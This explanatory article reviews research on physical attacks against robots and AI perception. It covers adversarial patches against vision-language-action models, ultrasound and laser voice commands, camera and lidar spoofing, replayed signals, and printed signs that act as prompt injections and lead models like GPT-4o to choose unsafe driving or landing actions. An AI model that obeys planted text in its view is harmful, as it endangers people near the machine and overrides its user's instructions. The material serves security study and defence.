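Taowen Wang's group printed their patch and ran 100 trials on a real arm, using tasks that the robot could normally do. The robot failed 43 per cent of the trials, compared with 100 per cent in simulation. Some of their tables label results "physical" although they come from simulated trials with patches computed from real-world images. Lu and colleagues use the label in the same way. They also ran a small test on a real robot, with three tasks repeated three times, and the robot failed every run.

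Li and colleagues measured a 42.5 per cent failure rate over 200 trials on another robot arm. That figure includes failures that would have happened anyway. There may have been many, because a copy of the same model, which they had tampered with for a backdoor experiment, completed only 60 per cent of its tasks when no trigger was present.

The clearest evidence comes from Xiaofei Wang's group, who ran two tasks 50 times each with and without a patch. With the patch, success fell by more than four fifths in both tasks, from 72 to 12 per cent for putting a bottle into a pot and from 58 to 8 per cent for moving a toy tiger between bowls. The group did not compare the patch with a harmless picture in the same place, however, so the computed pattern may not account for the whole drop.

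The conditions also favoured the attacker. The camera was fixed overhead, and a rigid support held the patch facing it. The arm tests by Taowen Wang's group and by Han and colleagues also used one fixed camera. A humanoid with a camera in its head would see a patch from changing distances and angles, and sometimes not at all. Lighting and printing also change the patch's colours, and an attacker who wants to compensate has to learn how it will look in that room through that camera. These experiments show that a patch can defeat a VLA on a real arm, but they cover only a few short tasks in prepared scenes.

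### What happened when researchers tried commercial cars

Tests of traffic-sign recognition in cars give some idea of how well laboratory attacks carry over to products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at a security conference in February 2025, Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested four car models from major brands. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the recognition system. They computed each attack on two public recognition models and tried it on stop signs and 25 mph signs, depending on which signs each car could recognise.

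There were 30 combinations, each tested three times. The attack failed every time in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two, which both involved hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars.

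Three runs are too few to judge any single combination, because an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But if the attacks had worked on cars as often as their papers suggested, far more than two combinations would have shown some success. The two that did succeed show that products are not safe from this kind of attack.

Part of the explanation may be memory. In three of the four cars, a sign that had been visible for one second stayed in the system's memory until the car passed its position, even if the researchers had removed the sign a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, one success is enough. If each of $k$ moments gave the attacker an independent chance $q$, the two probabilities would be

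$$P(\text{hide}) = q^{k}, \qquad P(\text{invent}) = 1-(1-q)^{k}.$$

With hypothetical values of 0.9 for $q$ and 10 for $k$, hiding the sign would work 35 per cent of the time, and creating a false one would almost always work. Ningfei Wang's group recalculated published results to account for memory. The success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

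Memory can't explain all the results. The one car without memory also resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled twice had it. The researchers couldn't inspect the manufacturers' software, and they drove at 5 mph on a car park roof in bright sun, so other causes are possible. They also tested only attacks that hide signs, which are the harder kind against a system with memory.

The 6.7 per cent figure comes from cars with sign recognition, so it doesn't predict how a household robot running on a VLA would fare. The comparison does show that the software around a model can change an attack's success rate severalfold. A robot that remembers where it saw the medicine might cope with a patch that briefly hides the box, but it might also remember a false detection long after the patch is gone.

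### Can a patch choose a new task?

An attacker who injects text can name a new task, which the model can already turn into a plan. In Dorzhiev's simulation, injected text sent the robot to a zone the attacker had chosen. Most patches against VLAs only make the robot fail. Some researchers call their patches targeted, but the target is often very simple. Taowen Wang's group forced chosen components of the movement to a set value, usually zero. Han and colleagues made the arm hold still or move forward, and counted any task failure as a success. In their test on a real arm, the arm stopped when the printed patch came into view and carried on when they took it away. In late 2025, Li and colleagues concluded that existing attacks mostly made tasks fail or froze the robot.

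Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, have since shown that a patch can do more. They attacked VLAs that produce intermediate reasoning before they move, such as a box around the object to grasp, a planned path or a short description of the next subtask. To test how much this reasoning matters, they gave the models an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. One model, GraspVLA, followed the reasoning in 94.2 per cent of trials and never followed the instruction. In the other two models, instruction and reasoning had roughly equal influence.

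The attackers then computed patches that made the models produce reasoning for the attacker's task while the user's instruction stayed the same. They counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the attacker's task. In simulation, the patches succeeded in 75.8 per cent of trials with GraspVLA, 48.1 per cent with MolmoAct and 33.7 per cent with InstructVLA, an average of 52.5 per cent. Random noise succeeded in 1.6 per cent, and a patch aimed only at the robot's movements in 5.5 per cent.

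In tests on a real robot arm running GraspVLA, the user asked for a carrot and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a knife. With the patch flat on the table, the robot picked up the knife in 5 of 15 trials. When the patch was used as a tablecloth under the objects, it did so in 19 of 50 trials, and in 17 of 50 with a version that looked more like a normal picture. The patch corrupted at least one reasoning step in 13 of the first 15 trials, so misleading the model briefly was much easier than controlling it until the robot had grasped the knife. MolmoAct showed a similar pattern in simulation, where the smallest patches left the user's task largely intact, somewhat larger ones nearly stopped the robot, and only the largest made it do the attacker's task.

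A patch of this kind is still less flexible than text, because an attacker who wants to change the goal has to compute and print a new pattern instead of editing a sentence. Huang and colleagues computed a separate patch for each pair of tasks, all of them simple pick-and-place jobs, with full access to the model. On a different version of the same model, the attack's success rate fell from 48 to 18 per cent for MolmoAct and from 33 to 9 per cent for InstructVLA. Rewording the user's request cut the rate from 67 to 25 per cent in a test on InstructVLA, but made little difference to MolmoAct.

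If a robot's planner relies on labels from a separate vision model, an attacker may not need to control the planner's reasoning. The sticker on the medicine box only has to make the vision model give a wrong label of the attacker's choice, which Brown and colleagues could already do with a classifier.

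## What can light, sound, interference and replayed signals do to sensors?

In signal injection, an attacker sends light, sound or electromagnetic energy into a sensor so that it records false data. A printed patch, by contrast, misleads the model but leaves the camera working properly. The attacker can also switch an injected signal on for a few seconds and leave nothing behind in the room.

Most sensors turn a physical quantity into a voltage, which electronics then amplify, filter and convert into numbers. False data can enter because the sensor responds to energy regardless of its source, or because one of its parts responds to a kind of energy the sensor wasn't designed to measure. Either way, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out, the corruption happens before any digital processing. Software that checks messages or files therefore receives false data from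 the right device by the usual route.

### Microphones that record silent speech

The microphones in phones and smart speakers contain a thin membrane that bends with the air pressure. A circuit turns the bending into a voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, and a filter removes frequencies too high for people to hear. Ideally the output would be proportional to the input, but real components add a small squared term:

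$$s_{\text{out}} = A\,s_{\text{in}} + B\,s_{\text{in}}^{2}$$

Suppose $s_{\text{in}}$ consists of two tones with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$, both too high to hear. Squaring their sum produces several new tones, including one at $f_1 - f_2$, which can fall within the range of speech. The filter then removes the two original tones and keeps the one at $f_1 - f_2$. With a more complex ultrasound signal, the same effect can create a whole spoken command inside the microphone's circuit.

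In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) used this effect against seven speech systems, including Siri and Alexa, on 16 kinds of device. Their inaudible commands started a video call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. Each type of attack worked on at least one system.

These early attacks were limited by distance and worked from between 2 cm and 1.75 m away, according to *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020). More power didn't help, because the attacker's loudspeaker also has a squared term and starts to emit the command audibly. Spreading the signal over many loudspeakers extended the range to about 7.6 m in open space. In *SUAD*, Chao Liu, Zhezheng Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent ultrasound through solid material instead of air, and activated the voice assistants on six phones with success rates above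 89.8 per cent. The underlying weakness has lasted partly because it is hard to fix. A filter in front of the amplifier would reduce it, but *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that modifying commercial microphones and adding filters outside them both present practical difficulties.

Sugawara's team discovered that microphones respond to light of varying brightness as if it were sound. They used a laser to give commands to voice assistants from much further away, up to 110 m, including through closed windows and from another building. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and can often also see the device's indicator lights, which show whether it has accepted the command. The team later reported on a poster for *Light Commands* that the attack had worked on more than 17 devices. Their preliminary explanation was that light produces both electrical and acoustic effects inside the microphone.

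Many of the products had no effective way to check who was speaking, so the injected commands could unlock front doors, open garages and start cars linked to the owner's account. Their security depended on walls to keep everyone but legitimate users out of speaking range. A robot that takes spoken orders from anyone in the kitchen depends on the same protection. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025) lists ultrasound and laser commands among the threats to humanoid robots, but the experiments it cites for these attacks targeted voice assistants.

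### What can go wrong inside a camera

In a digital camera, a lens focuses light onto a chip, which converts the brightness at each point into an electrical signal. Many chips do this row by row. The rows travel to a processor that reconstructs the colours. Some cameras also contain a motion sensor that helps to steady the picture. *Phantom Menace* (Xuancun Lu, Jiaxiang Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects six published attacks that interfere at different points along this path.

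| Attack | What it exploits | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | The chip can register only a limited amount of light | Glare hides the scene |
| Light projection | The chip can't distinguish projected light from light reflected by objects | A false image lies over the real one |
| Laser colour strips | The chip records rows at slightly different times, so a flickering laser reaches only some of them | Coloured bands |
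| Electromagnetic colour strips | Interference destroys rows on their way to the processor, which upsets the colours of later rows | Purple bands |
| Electromagnetic truncation | Interference corrupts the information about where the image data belongs | Parts of different frames appear joined together |
| Ultrasound blur | Sound shakes the motion sensor, and the camera corrects for a movement that didn't happen | Blur |

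The effects of these attacks can outlast the signal that corrupts the image. In *SEE NO EVIL*, Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque (2025) modelled acoustic and electromagnetic attacks on a system that tracks objects from a verbal description, such as "red moving cars". The tracker compares each new frame with information stored from earlier ones. If it stores $T$ frames, one corrupted frame can affect its decisions in the next $T-1$. The attacker is assumed to know the whole model and how the camera reacts to interference, which is far more knowledge than dazzling a camera requires.

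### Lidar on a moving car

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and measures how long the reflection takes to return. Sato and colleagues illustrate the principle in the slides for their 2025 study of attacks on cars. If $c$ is the speed of light and $\Delta t$ the delay, the distance to the object is

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

Dividing by two accounts for the light's trip out and back. For example, a delay of 100 billionths of a second means an object is 15 m away. The receiver measures only when light arrives, so an attacker can fake a reflection with a laser.

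*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) covers two kinds of attack. An injection attack creates an object that isn't there. Its most effective form requires the attacker to know where the lidar is pointing at each instant, which many newer models prevent by varying their timing at random. A removal attack hides a real object by overwhelming its reflections with stronger pulses, so the measured points scatter and the software no longer recognises a shape. Some newer lidars also send pulses in a pattern they can recognise when the light returns. Both the random timing and the pulse pattern make attacks harder, although manufacturers added them to stop lidars from interfering with each other.

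Earlier experiments on moving targets used relative speeds of at most 5 km/h and ranges of up to 15 m. Sato's team had a person drive a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside device tracked the lidar from as far as 110 m away and fired at it. At 60 km/h, the removal attack on one of the newer lidars succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, which is roughly its braking distance without any allowance for reaction time. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 m, so the attack caused the failures in that range.

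Results for a lidar with recognisable pulses are harder to interpret because the software often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. At 30 to 40 m, a modified attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time, but the software found the pedestrian only 53 per cent of the time without an attack. At 20 to 30 m, those figures were 50 and 49 per cent. If the success rate counts every missed detection, the attack made no difference in the nearer range.

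The team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it when the attack hid it from the lidar. In another test, the vehicle stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. Safety and the size of the site limited these tests to 5 and 15 km/h, so the argument that an attack could cause a high-speed crash combines missed detections in a human-driven car with a slow collision in an automated one.

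The self-driving vehicle detected obstacles with an older lidar that scans in a predictable pattern, and the road was straight and flat. A commercial robotaxi can also use cameras and radar. Sato's team doubt that combining sensors is yet a sufficient defence, but did not test a vehicle that combined them. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated changing a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. An indoor robot moves much more slowly than a car, so it has more time to take another reading, and an attacker with a laser would need a line of sight into the room.

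### Eight attacks on four robot models

*Phantom Menace*, by Xuancun Lu's group, extends this work from single sensors to robots run by VLAs. It tests the six camera attacks in the table above and two microphone attacks on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast, which were also used in the patch experiments. One microphone attack drowns out the user's instruction with inaudible noise, and the other adds a false instruction after it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model.

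For the simulated tests, the group recorded the effects of real attacks or recreated effects that other researchers had documented. They applied the camera effects to images from the LIBERO benchmark at weak, medium and strong settings. They used a blank instruction to represent one that had been drowned out, and a false instruction that told the robot to disregard its task and stay still. They then used settings from the simulations to test a real arm, which had one camera facing the table, another on its wrist, and a microphone connected to a speech recogniser. The arm's task was to pick up a block and place it somewhere else.

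The table gives the average task success rate across the four LIBERO suites in simulation, then the number of successes in ten trials on the real arm. The simulated camera attacks use the strong setting.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%; 5 | 97%; 8 | 94%; 10 | 86%; 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%; 0 | 48%; 0 | 53%; 0 | 61%; 0 |
| Light projection | 39%; 0 | 93%; 1 | 91%; 1 | 84%; 0 |
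| Electromagnetic colour strips | 46%; 0 | 96%; 0 | 93%; 6 | 84%; 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2%; 0 | 66%; 0 | 76%; 0 | 76%; 0 |
| Laser colour strips | 6%; 0 | 83%; 0 | 76%; 3 | 78%; 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%; 0 | 45%; 0 | 61%; 1 | 68%; 0 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0%; 0 | 62%; 7 | 18%; 0 | 38%; 3 |
| False instruction added | 47%; 3 | 2%; 0 | 78%; 9 | 86%; 9 |

In simulation, OpenVLA was by far the most sensitive to camera attacks. Even the weakest ultrasound blur cut its success in the Spatial suite from 84.7 to 3.4 per cent, while the other three models stayed at 94 per cent or above. Xuancun Lu's group attribute the others' resistance to their use of several cameras and, in OpenVLA-OFT, data on the robot's joint positions. That may be right, but the models also differ in design and training, and the group didn't test the same model with and without the extra camera.

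Success rates fell more on long tasks, as they did with patches. Under strong truncation, π0 completed 95.2 per cent of the Spatial tasks but only 44.8 per cent of the Long ones. A robot that fails at its task can also cause damage. On the real arm, grippers opened and dropped objects, arms collided with their surroundings, and robots picked up the wrong thing or moved erratically.

### How well the simulation predicted the arm

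Xuancun Lu's group report "strong alignment" between the simulated and physical results, which is broadly fair for the microphone attacks. In both settings, the false instruction defeated OpenVLA-OFT and hardly affected π0-fast, and drowning out the instruction did the least harm to OpenVLA-OFT. The results match less closely for π0. On the physical arm, the false instruction reduced its successes by only one trial in ten, but in simulation its average success rate fell from 94 to 78 per cent, with the largest drop in the Goal suite, from 95.8 to 56.7 per cent.

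The camera results support the claim much less well. Across the six strong camera attacks, π0 completed an average of 75 per cent of its simulated tasks but only 11 of 60 trials on the arm. OpenVLA-OFT went from 72 per cent to 1 trial in 60, and π0-fast from 75 per cent to none. The gap is clearest under light projection, where π0 succeeded in 77 to 98 per cent of simulated tasks, depending on the suite, but in only 1 of 10 trials on the arm. Ten trials is a small sample, but a robot with a true success rate of 77 per cent would succeed at most once in ten trials only about one time in 70,000.

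Camera attacks could do harm both in simulation and on the physical arm, but the two settings differed in which attacks were dangerous. A developer with only the simulated results would have given low priority to light projection and electromagnetic colour strips for three of the four models. On the arm, however, projection was almost as damaging as a laser shone straight into the camera.

The attack may have been stronger in reality than in the simulator, which only added a recorded pattern to the image. Light from a real projector also falls on objects and can change how the camera sets its exposure. But the robots and their training also differed. In simulation, the group had fine-tuned each model on LIBERO's data and tested it on the benchmark's tasks. For the real arm, they fine-tuned the models on one hour of demonstrations of a single task. Models trained on so little data from the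 room may fail whenever the image differs from that data, whether or not the disturbance is well designed. The group didn't test a harmless change, such as light from an ordinary lamp, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) shone a coloured spotlight on a robot's workspace without aiming anything at the camera. In simulation, random light settings cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small openly available VLA, from 58–89 per cent to 8–22 per cent, depending on the suite. When they searched for the worst settings, it fell to zero. On a real arm, a chosen spotlight cut success at putting a red ball in a bin from 67.5 per cent to zero over 40 trials.

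Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the main problem is often poor generalisation, and that an attacker doesn't need advanced knowledge to exploit it. The same weakness could explain much of what happened to the robot arm in *Phantom Menace*. If so, those results don't reliably show how much damage each type of signal does to a well-trained robot, though a lamp might still be enough to stop a poorly trained one.

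### Are obedient models easier to hijack by voice?

The false instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0 successes in 10 on the arm, while π0 and π0-fast each succeeded 9 times. Xuancun Lu's group attribute the difference to how closely each model follows instructions. A component of OpenVLA-OFT uses the wording of the instruction to adjust how the model processes images, which should make it follow instructions more closely, including an attacker's. The group suggest that the π0 models may instead have memorised which actions go with which scenes.

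This would be an uncomfortable trade-off, since developers want robots that follow instructions. The spoofed voice also arrives through the same channel as real commands, so there is no obvious reason why a model that follows instructions would ignore it.

The trials with no instruction complicate the explanation that OpenVLA-OFT depends most on instructions and π0 works from memory. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 7 of 10 of these trials on the arm and π0 in none, although under that explanation losing the instruction should have hurt OpenVLA-OFT most. The simulations show the same pattern, with average success rates of 62 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 18 per cent for π0.

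Needing an instruction and being diverted by an extra one may be separate weaknesses. OpenVLA-OFT could often work out its task from the scene but was diverted when an added sentence told it to do something else. π0 needed some instruction to start, but the attack left the user's instruction in place and added a sentence after it. π0 may also have failed with a blank instruction because its training included nothing like it.

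In LIBERO's Goal suite, every task uses the same objects in the same arrangement, so only the instruction specifies which task to do. Without an instruction, no model completed more than 10.2 per cent of tasks. In the Object suite, where the task can be inferred from the scene, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6 per cent without an instruction. A robot in a real kitchen is closer to the Goal suite, because the same drawer and the same medicine could be part of many different requests.

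The group's explanation is therefore plausible for OpenVLA-OFT but does not fully account for all four models. The group also tested only one false instruction and reported task success rather than how often the arm stayed still, as the attacker wanted. An arm confused by the longer sentence would have scored the same as one that obeyed it.

### Training a model on disturbed images

In adversarial training, developers add examples of attacks to a model's training data so that it learns to act correctly despite them. Xuancun Lu's group used attacked examples for 30 per cent of the data, covering all six camera attacks at varying strengths. The table shows OpenVLA's success rate in simulation under medium-strength attacks, averaged over the four suites.

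| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | 53% | 70% |
| Light projection | 42% | 45% |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 43% | 62% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4% | 16% |
| Laser colour strips | 24% | 68% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 44% |

Recovery from blur and laser strips was substantial, but truncation remained a serious problem. Success under truncation rose from 4.6 to 35.6 per cent in the Spatial suite, but reached only 3.4 per cent in the Object suite and stayed at zero in the Long suite. One likely reason is that truncation replaces some of the current scene with part of another frame, and training can't restore the missing information. OpenVLA-OFT, which combines several camera views, recovered from 75 to 93 per cent. But missing information can't explain the weak result for light projection, because objects usually remain visible beneath the projected image.

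Averaged over the suites, the defence reduced performance without an attack by less than three percentage points for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and did not reduce it for π0-fast. On the Long tasks, however, π0 lost almost eight points. Medium attacks had affected the three stronger models less, so the defence had less performance to recover.

These results all come from simulation. The group did not test the retrained models on the arm, where camera attacks had done much more harm than the simulator predicted. It also tested the models on the same six kinds of attack it had trained them on, so the results don't show protection against a new kind. Training on camera attacks can't be expected to help against a spoofed voice either. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 kinds of disturbance and found that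 existing VLAs hardened against visual disturbances were no more robust to disturbances in other kinds of input.

Training a model to resist the spotlight can also make it ignore colours it needs for its task. Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on images with randomly altered colours, and the spotlight almost stopped affecting it in simulation because the model largely ignored colour. It did about as well on grey images as on coloured ones. When a real arm had to choose between a red and a blue ball in normal light, the model's success rate was 48.8 per cent, compared with 78.8 per cent without the extra training. Varying brightness and saturation but not hue during training raised the rate to 95.0 per cent in normal light and 88.8 per cent under the spotlight. The same method helped π0.5, a later Physical Intelligence model, much less with colours. It chose the right ball and completed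 the task in only 51.3 per cent of trials in normal light.

### Replaying a signal that was once true

In a replay attack, the attacker presents a genuine signal again at a time or place where it is no longer true. Suppose the owner tells the kitchen robot on Monday to throw away the expired medicine in the drawer. On Thursday, when the drawer contains a new supply, someone plays a recording of the order. The voice is the owner's, the owner has the authority to give the order, and the request sounds reasonable, but it was meant for Monday's medicine.

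A voice check offers limited protection even when it works on live speech. Zhang and colleagues describe a common arrangement in 2017, in which Siri responded to the wake phrase only in its owner's voice but then accepted a command from anyone. An attacker could play a recording of the owner saying the wake phrase, then give a command in any voice.

For satellite positioning, replay can move a receiver to the wrong place on its own map. The receiver compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Its measured distance to satellite $i$ is

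$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b,$$

where $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $x$ the receiver's position, and $b$ the error of the receiver's clock. If an attacker records all the signals at another place $x'$ and rebroadcasts them after a delay $\delta$, the measurement becomes

$$\rho_i = \lVert x' - s_i \rVert + c\,(b + \delta).$$

The extra delay is the same for every satellite, so the receiver treats it as an error in its own clock and calculates its position as $x'$. A digital signature in the satellite message would still be valid, because the satellite sent the message. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) studies the related threat of spoofed satellite signals against vehicles that combine satellite positioning with other sensors.

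Camera replay is familiar from building security. *SurFi* (2019) describes a 2013 demonstration in which researchers replaced a surveillance camera's live feed with a picture of an empty shop or lift. In 2015, another team looped video by tapping the cable between the camera and the monitoring system. Checking a recording for signs of manipulation won't reveal the attack if the recording is genuine. The same attack could show a household robot a clear floor after someone has stepped into its path.

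Replayed signals can also defeat checks that compare sensor readings with predictions. Control systems often predict the next sensor reading $\hat{y}$ and raise an alarm if the actual reading $y$ differs too much. *Chaotic Masking Protocol for Secure Communication and Attack Detection in Remote Estimation* (2024) proves that a replay can keep this difference at exactly zero while the attacker sends harmful commands to the machine. The proof assumes that the system settled into a steady state before the recording started and has no added defence against replay. An arm waiting beside a conveyor belt is nearly in a steady state, but a walking robot isn't. Its view should change with every step, so a replayed video would soon disagree with its joint sensors unless the attacker replayed those readings too.

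Sato and colleagues note that an attacker who records and replays a lidar's pulses can't make an object appear closer than the attacker's own position. The light has already travelled that far, and any delay in the equipment makes the object appear further away.

Digital messages can be replayed too. Someone with access to a robot's network can record a command or image and send it again later, and a signature alone won't show that it is out of date. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes an attack in which a program on the robot replaces the final image used as proof that the robot has finished its job, like a courier's photograph of a delivered meal. The program replaces the image before SROS 2, the security extension of ROS 2, authenticates it, so the substitute receives the same authentication as a real image.

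Resending an old instruction also differs from prompt injection because the words may be exactly those the user once wrote, leaving nothing for a filter that looks for planted commands to detect. The sender of a digital message can attach a counter or a time before signing, so the receiver can reject a number it has already received. Sound and light in a room carry no such number. When an attacker plays Monday's order aloud on Thursday, the microphone makes a new recording, and the robot's software gives it a new number and a valid signature.

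## Is a sign that gives orders a sensor attack or a prompt injection?

A sign that gives a robot orders reaches it through the camera but works as a prompt injection. As with the note on the fridge, the robot reads the words correctly but gives them too much authority. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, call this kind of attack "physical in delivery but linguistic in mechanism". The chance that it works depends on both:

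$$P(\text{obey}) = P(\text{in view}) \cdot P(\text{legible} \mid \text{in view}) \cdot P(\text{obey} \mid \text{legible})$$

The sign's position and size, the light and the camera determine whether the sign is in view and legible, and they matter in much the same way for an adversarial patch. If the model can read the sign, whether it obeys depends on how it treats instructions from strangers, as with a planted web page. A sharper camera can help the attacker by making the sign easier to read.

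### Signs aimed at drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested such signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a small openly available model. The team, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, used three tasks:

- A drone making an emergency landing has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- DriveLM, a driving system, uses images from six cameras to choose an action. The attacker shows it a sign telling it to make an unsafe move, such as driving on while pedestrians cross.
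- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, looks for a particular police department's car. The attacker writes the department's name on a different car.

The attacker can't touch the robot or its software, but can try out signs on the same model and knows the robot's task and system prompt. The goal is to find words $w$ and an appearance $a$ that work in as many views as possible:

$$\max_{w,\,a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(q,\ I_i \oplus (w,a)) = y_i\big]$$

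Here $I_i$ is one of $n$ pictures of the scene, $\oplus$ places the sign in it, $q$ is the robot's prompt, $f$ is the model and $y_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer. The attacker's problem resembles the one for a patch, except that the attacker searches over readable words and their colours instead of arbitrary patterns.

The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer. The no-sign rates are for the new pictures, which the team had not used to design the signs.

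| Task | Model | No sign | Sign, pictures used in design | Sign, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The paper's introduction and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* both give 95.5 per cent as the top success rate for tracking, but the highest tracking result in the paper's tables is 92.5 per cent. In the driving task, InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the new pictures even when they had no sign, so the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points.

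Signs designed for many views also worked better in unfamiliar scenes. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing picture, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 84 per cent of those pictures but only 48 per cent of new ones. With the general sign, the rate stayed at about 71 per cent. An attacker who plants text in a document doesn't face this problem, because the robot receives the same characters each time it retrieves them.

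In a flight simulator, a drone always landed on a clear roof when there was no sign. When the neighbouring roof, which was covered in debris, had a sign on it, the drone chose that roof in 92 per cent of runs.

The team then printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car with a second car blocking its way. The attack succeeded if the model chose to proceed when it should have stopped. GPT-4o made this unsafe choice 4 per cent of the time without a sign, 88 per cent with a sign on the blocking car and 93 per cent with one beside the route. For InternVL, the figures were 17, 54 and 42 per cent. These are rates of unsafe decisions about photographs from the car's camera, taken in varied positions and lighting, not collision rates. The comparison photographs contained no sign, not even a harmless one, so the test could not establish whether an unfamiliar object alone was enough to cause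 errors.

A further experiment, on the digital pictures, suggests that the attack's success depended mainly on the words. With optimised colours but poorly chosen words, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 6 per cent of landing pictures and no tracking pictures. With well-chosen words in plain colours, the rates were 26 and 87 per cent. If the attack worked by confusing the model's vision, the meaning of the words would not matter so much.

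Better colours raised the landing rate from 26 to 73 per cent, so appearance still mattered. UC Santa Cruz reports that the researchers don't yet know why. Poor legibility may explain part of the difference, but a person would read the same order in either version.

### When the model describes the danger and proceeds anyway

GPT-4o's written explanations suggest where the failure occurs. In one test with the robotic car, the model described the sign and noted that the car could hit walls or objects if it moved forward, but it chose to go ahead because it took the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward". In a driving picture, it identified pedestrians and other vehicles but still chose an unsafe turn because of a sign.

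A better obstacle detector would not have helped in these cases, because the model had already described the hazards but gave more weight to a paper sign. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Burbano and colleagues give examples without counting how often the model followed a sign despite describing a hazard. The experiment with different words and colours is stronger evidence that the attack works through language.

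The explanation from the car test also shows that the model treated the sign partly as evidence. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence against text in images, distinguishes text that a model takes as evidence about the scene from text that it follows as an instruction. In the tests by Burbano and colleagues, the driving signs gave orders, but the landing sign claimed that a roof was safe and the tracking sign was a false label. The highest success rates were for tracking, so they didn't come from signs that gave orders.

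False labels are a borderline case. In one tracking test, GPT-4o's explanation was that the car must be a police car because it had the police department's name written on it. The model read the words correctly but gave them too much weight. If a separate vision model had passed the planner only the label "police car", the planner would have received a false observation, as it does when a sticker makes the medicine box look like a carton.

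*Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies that second problem in household robots, using printed stickers to override the visual judgement of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared form. The paper also cites SCAM, a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by an average of 26 per cent. A filter that looks for commands would miss both kinds of false label.

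### Signs that work whatever the user asks

The attacker in *CHAI* knows the robot's task and prompt. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PPIA, an attack in which the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask and can't query the robot beforehand. The sign addresses the assistant by name and tells it to give a particular answer whatever the question. The attacker must know the name, but could learn it by overhearing the owner speak to the robot.

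In a small test, researchers told four assistants to assume they were called Nova. Two followed an order addressed to nobody in particular, none followed one addressed to Bob, and all four followed one addressed to Nova. The name shows who an order is for but not who wrote it, yet more of the assistants obeyed when the order used their name.

Ling and colleagues tested ten models in an indoor and an outdoor simulator, with more than 100 user requests covering questions, planning and navigation. Success rates were mostly above 70 per cent, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's ranged from 16 to 35 per cent. In navigation tests with a real ground vehicle, six models had success rates between 80 and 98 per cent.

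| Condition on the real vehicle | Attack success across six models |
|---|---|
| Sign 1 m away | 81% to 99% |
| Sign 5 m away | 5% to 36% |
| Sign viewed at 60 degrees | 3% to 31% |
| Night | 55% to 97% |

Ten volunteers rated the text's legibility at 5 out of 5 from 1 m and 2 out of 5 from 5 m. The models stopped following the sign's instructions at about the distance where people struggled to read it, as one would expect if the attack works through words. The match was imperfect, because in simulation success rates fell to between 34 and 65 per cent when the text was rotated by 45 degrees, although people could still read it easily. Distance gives only temporary protection, because a robot travelling towards a sign will eventually come close enough to read it.

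Ling and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen word appears in the model's answer. This measure is reasonable for the navigation tests, where the model had to choose from a short list of moves. But in the question-answering tests, an answer that mentioned the word while refusing to follow the sign would also count as a success.

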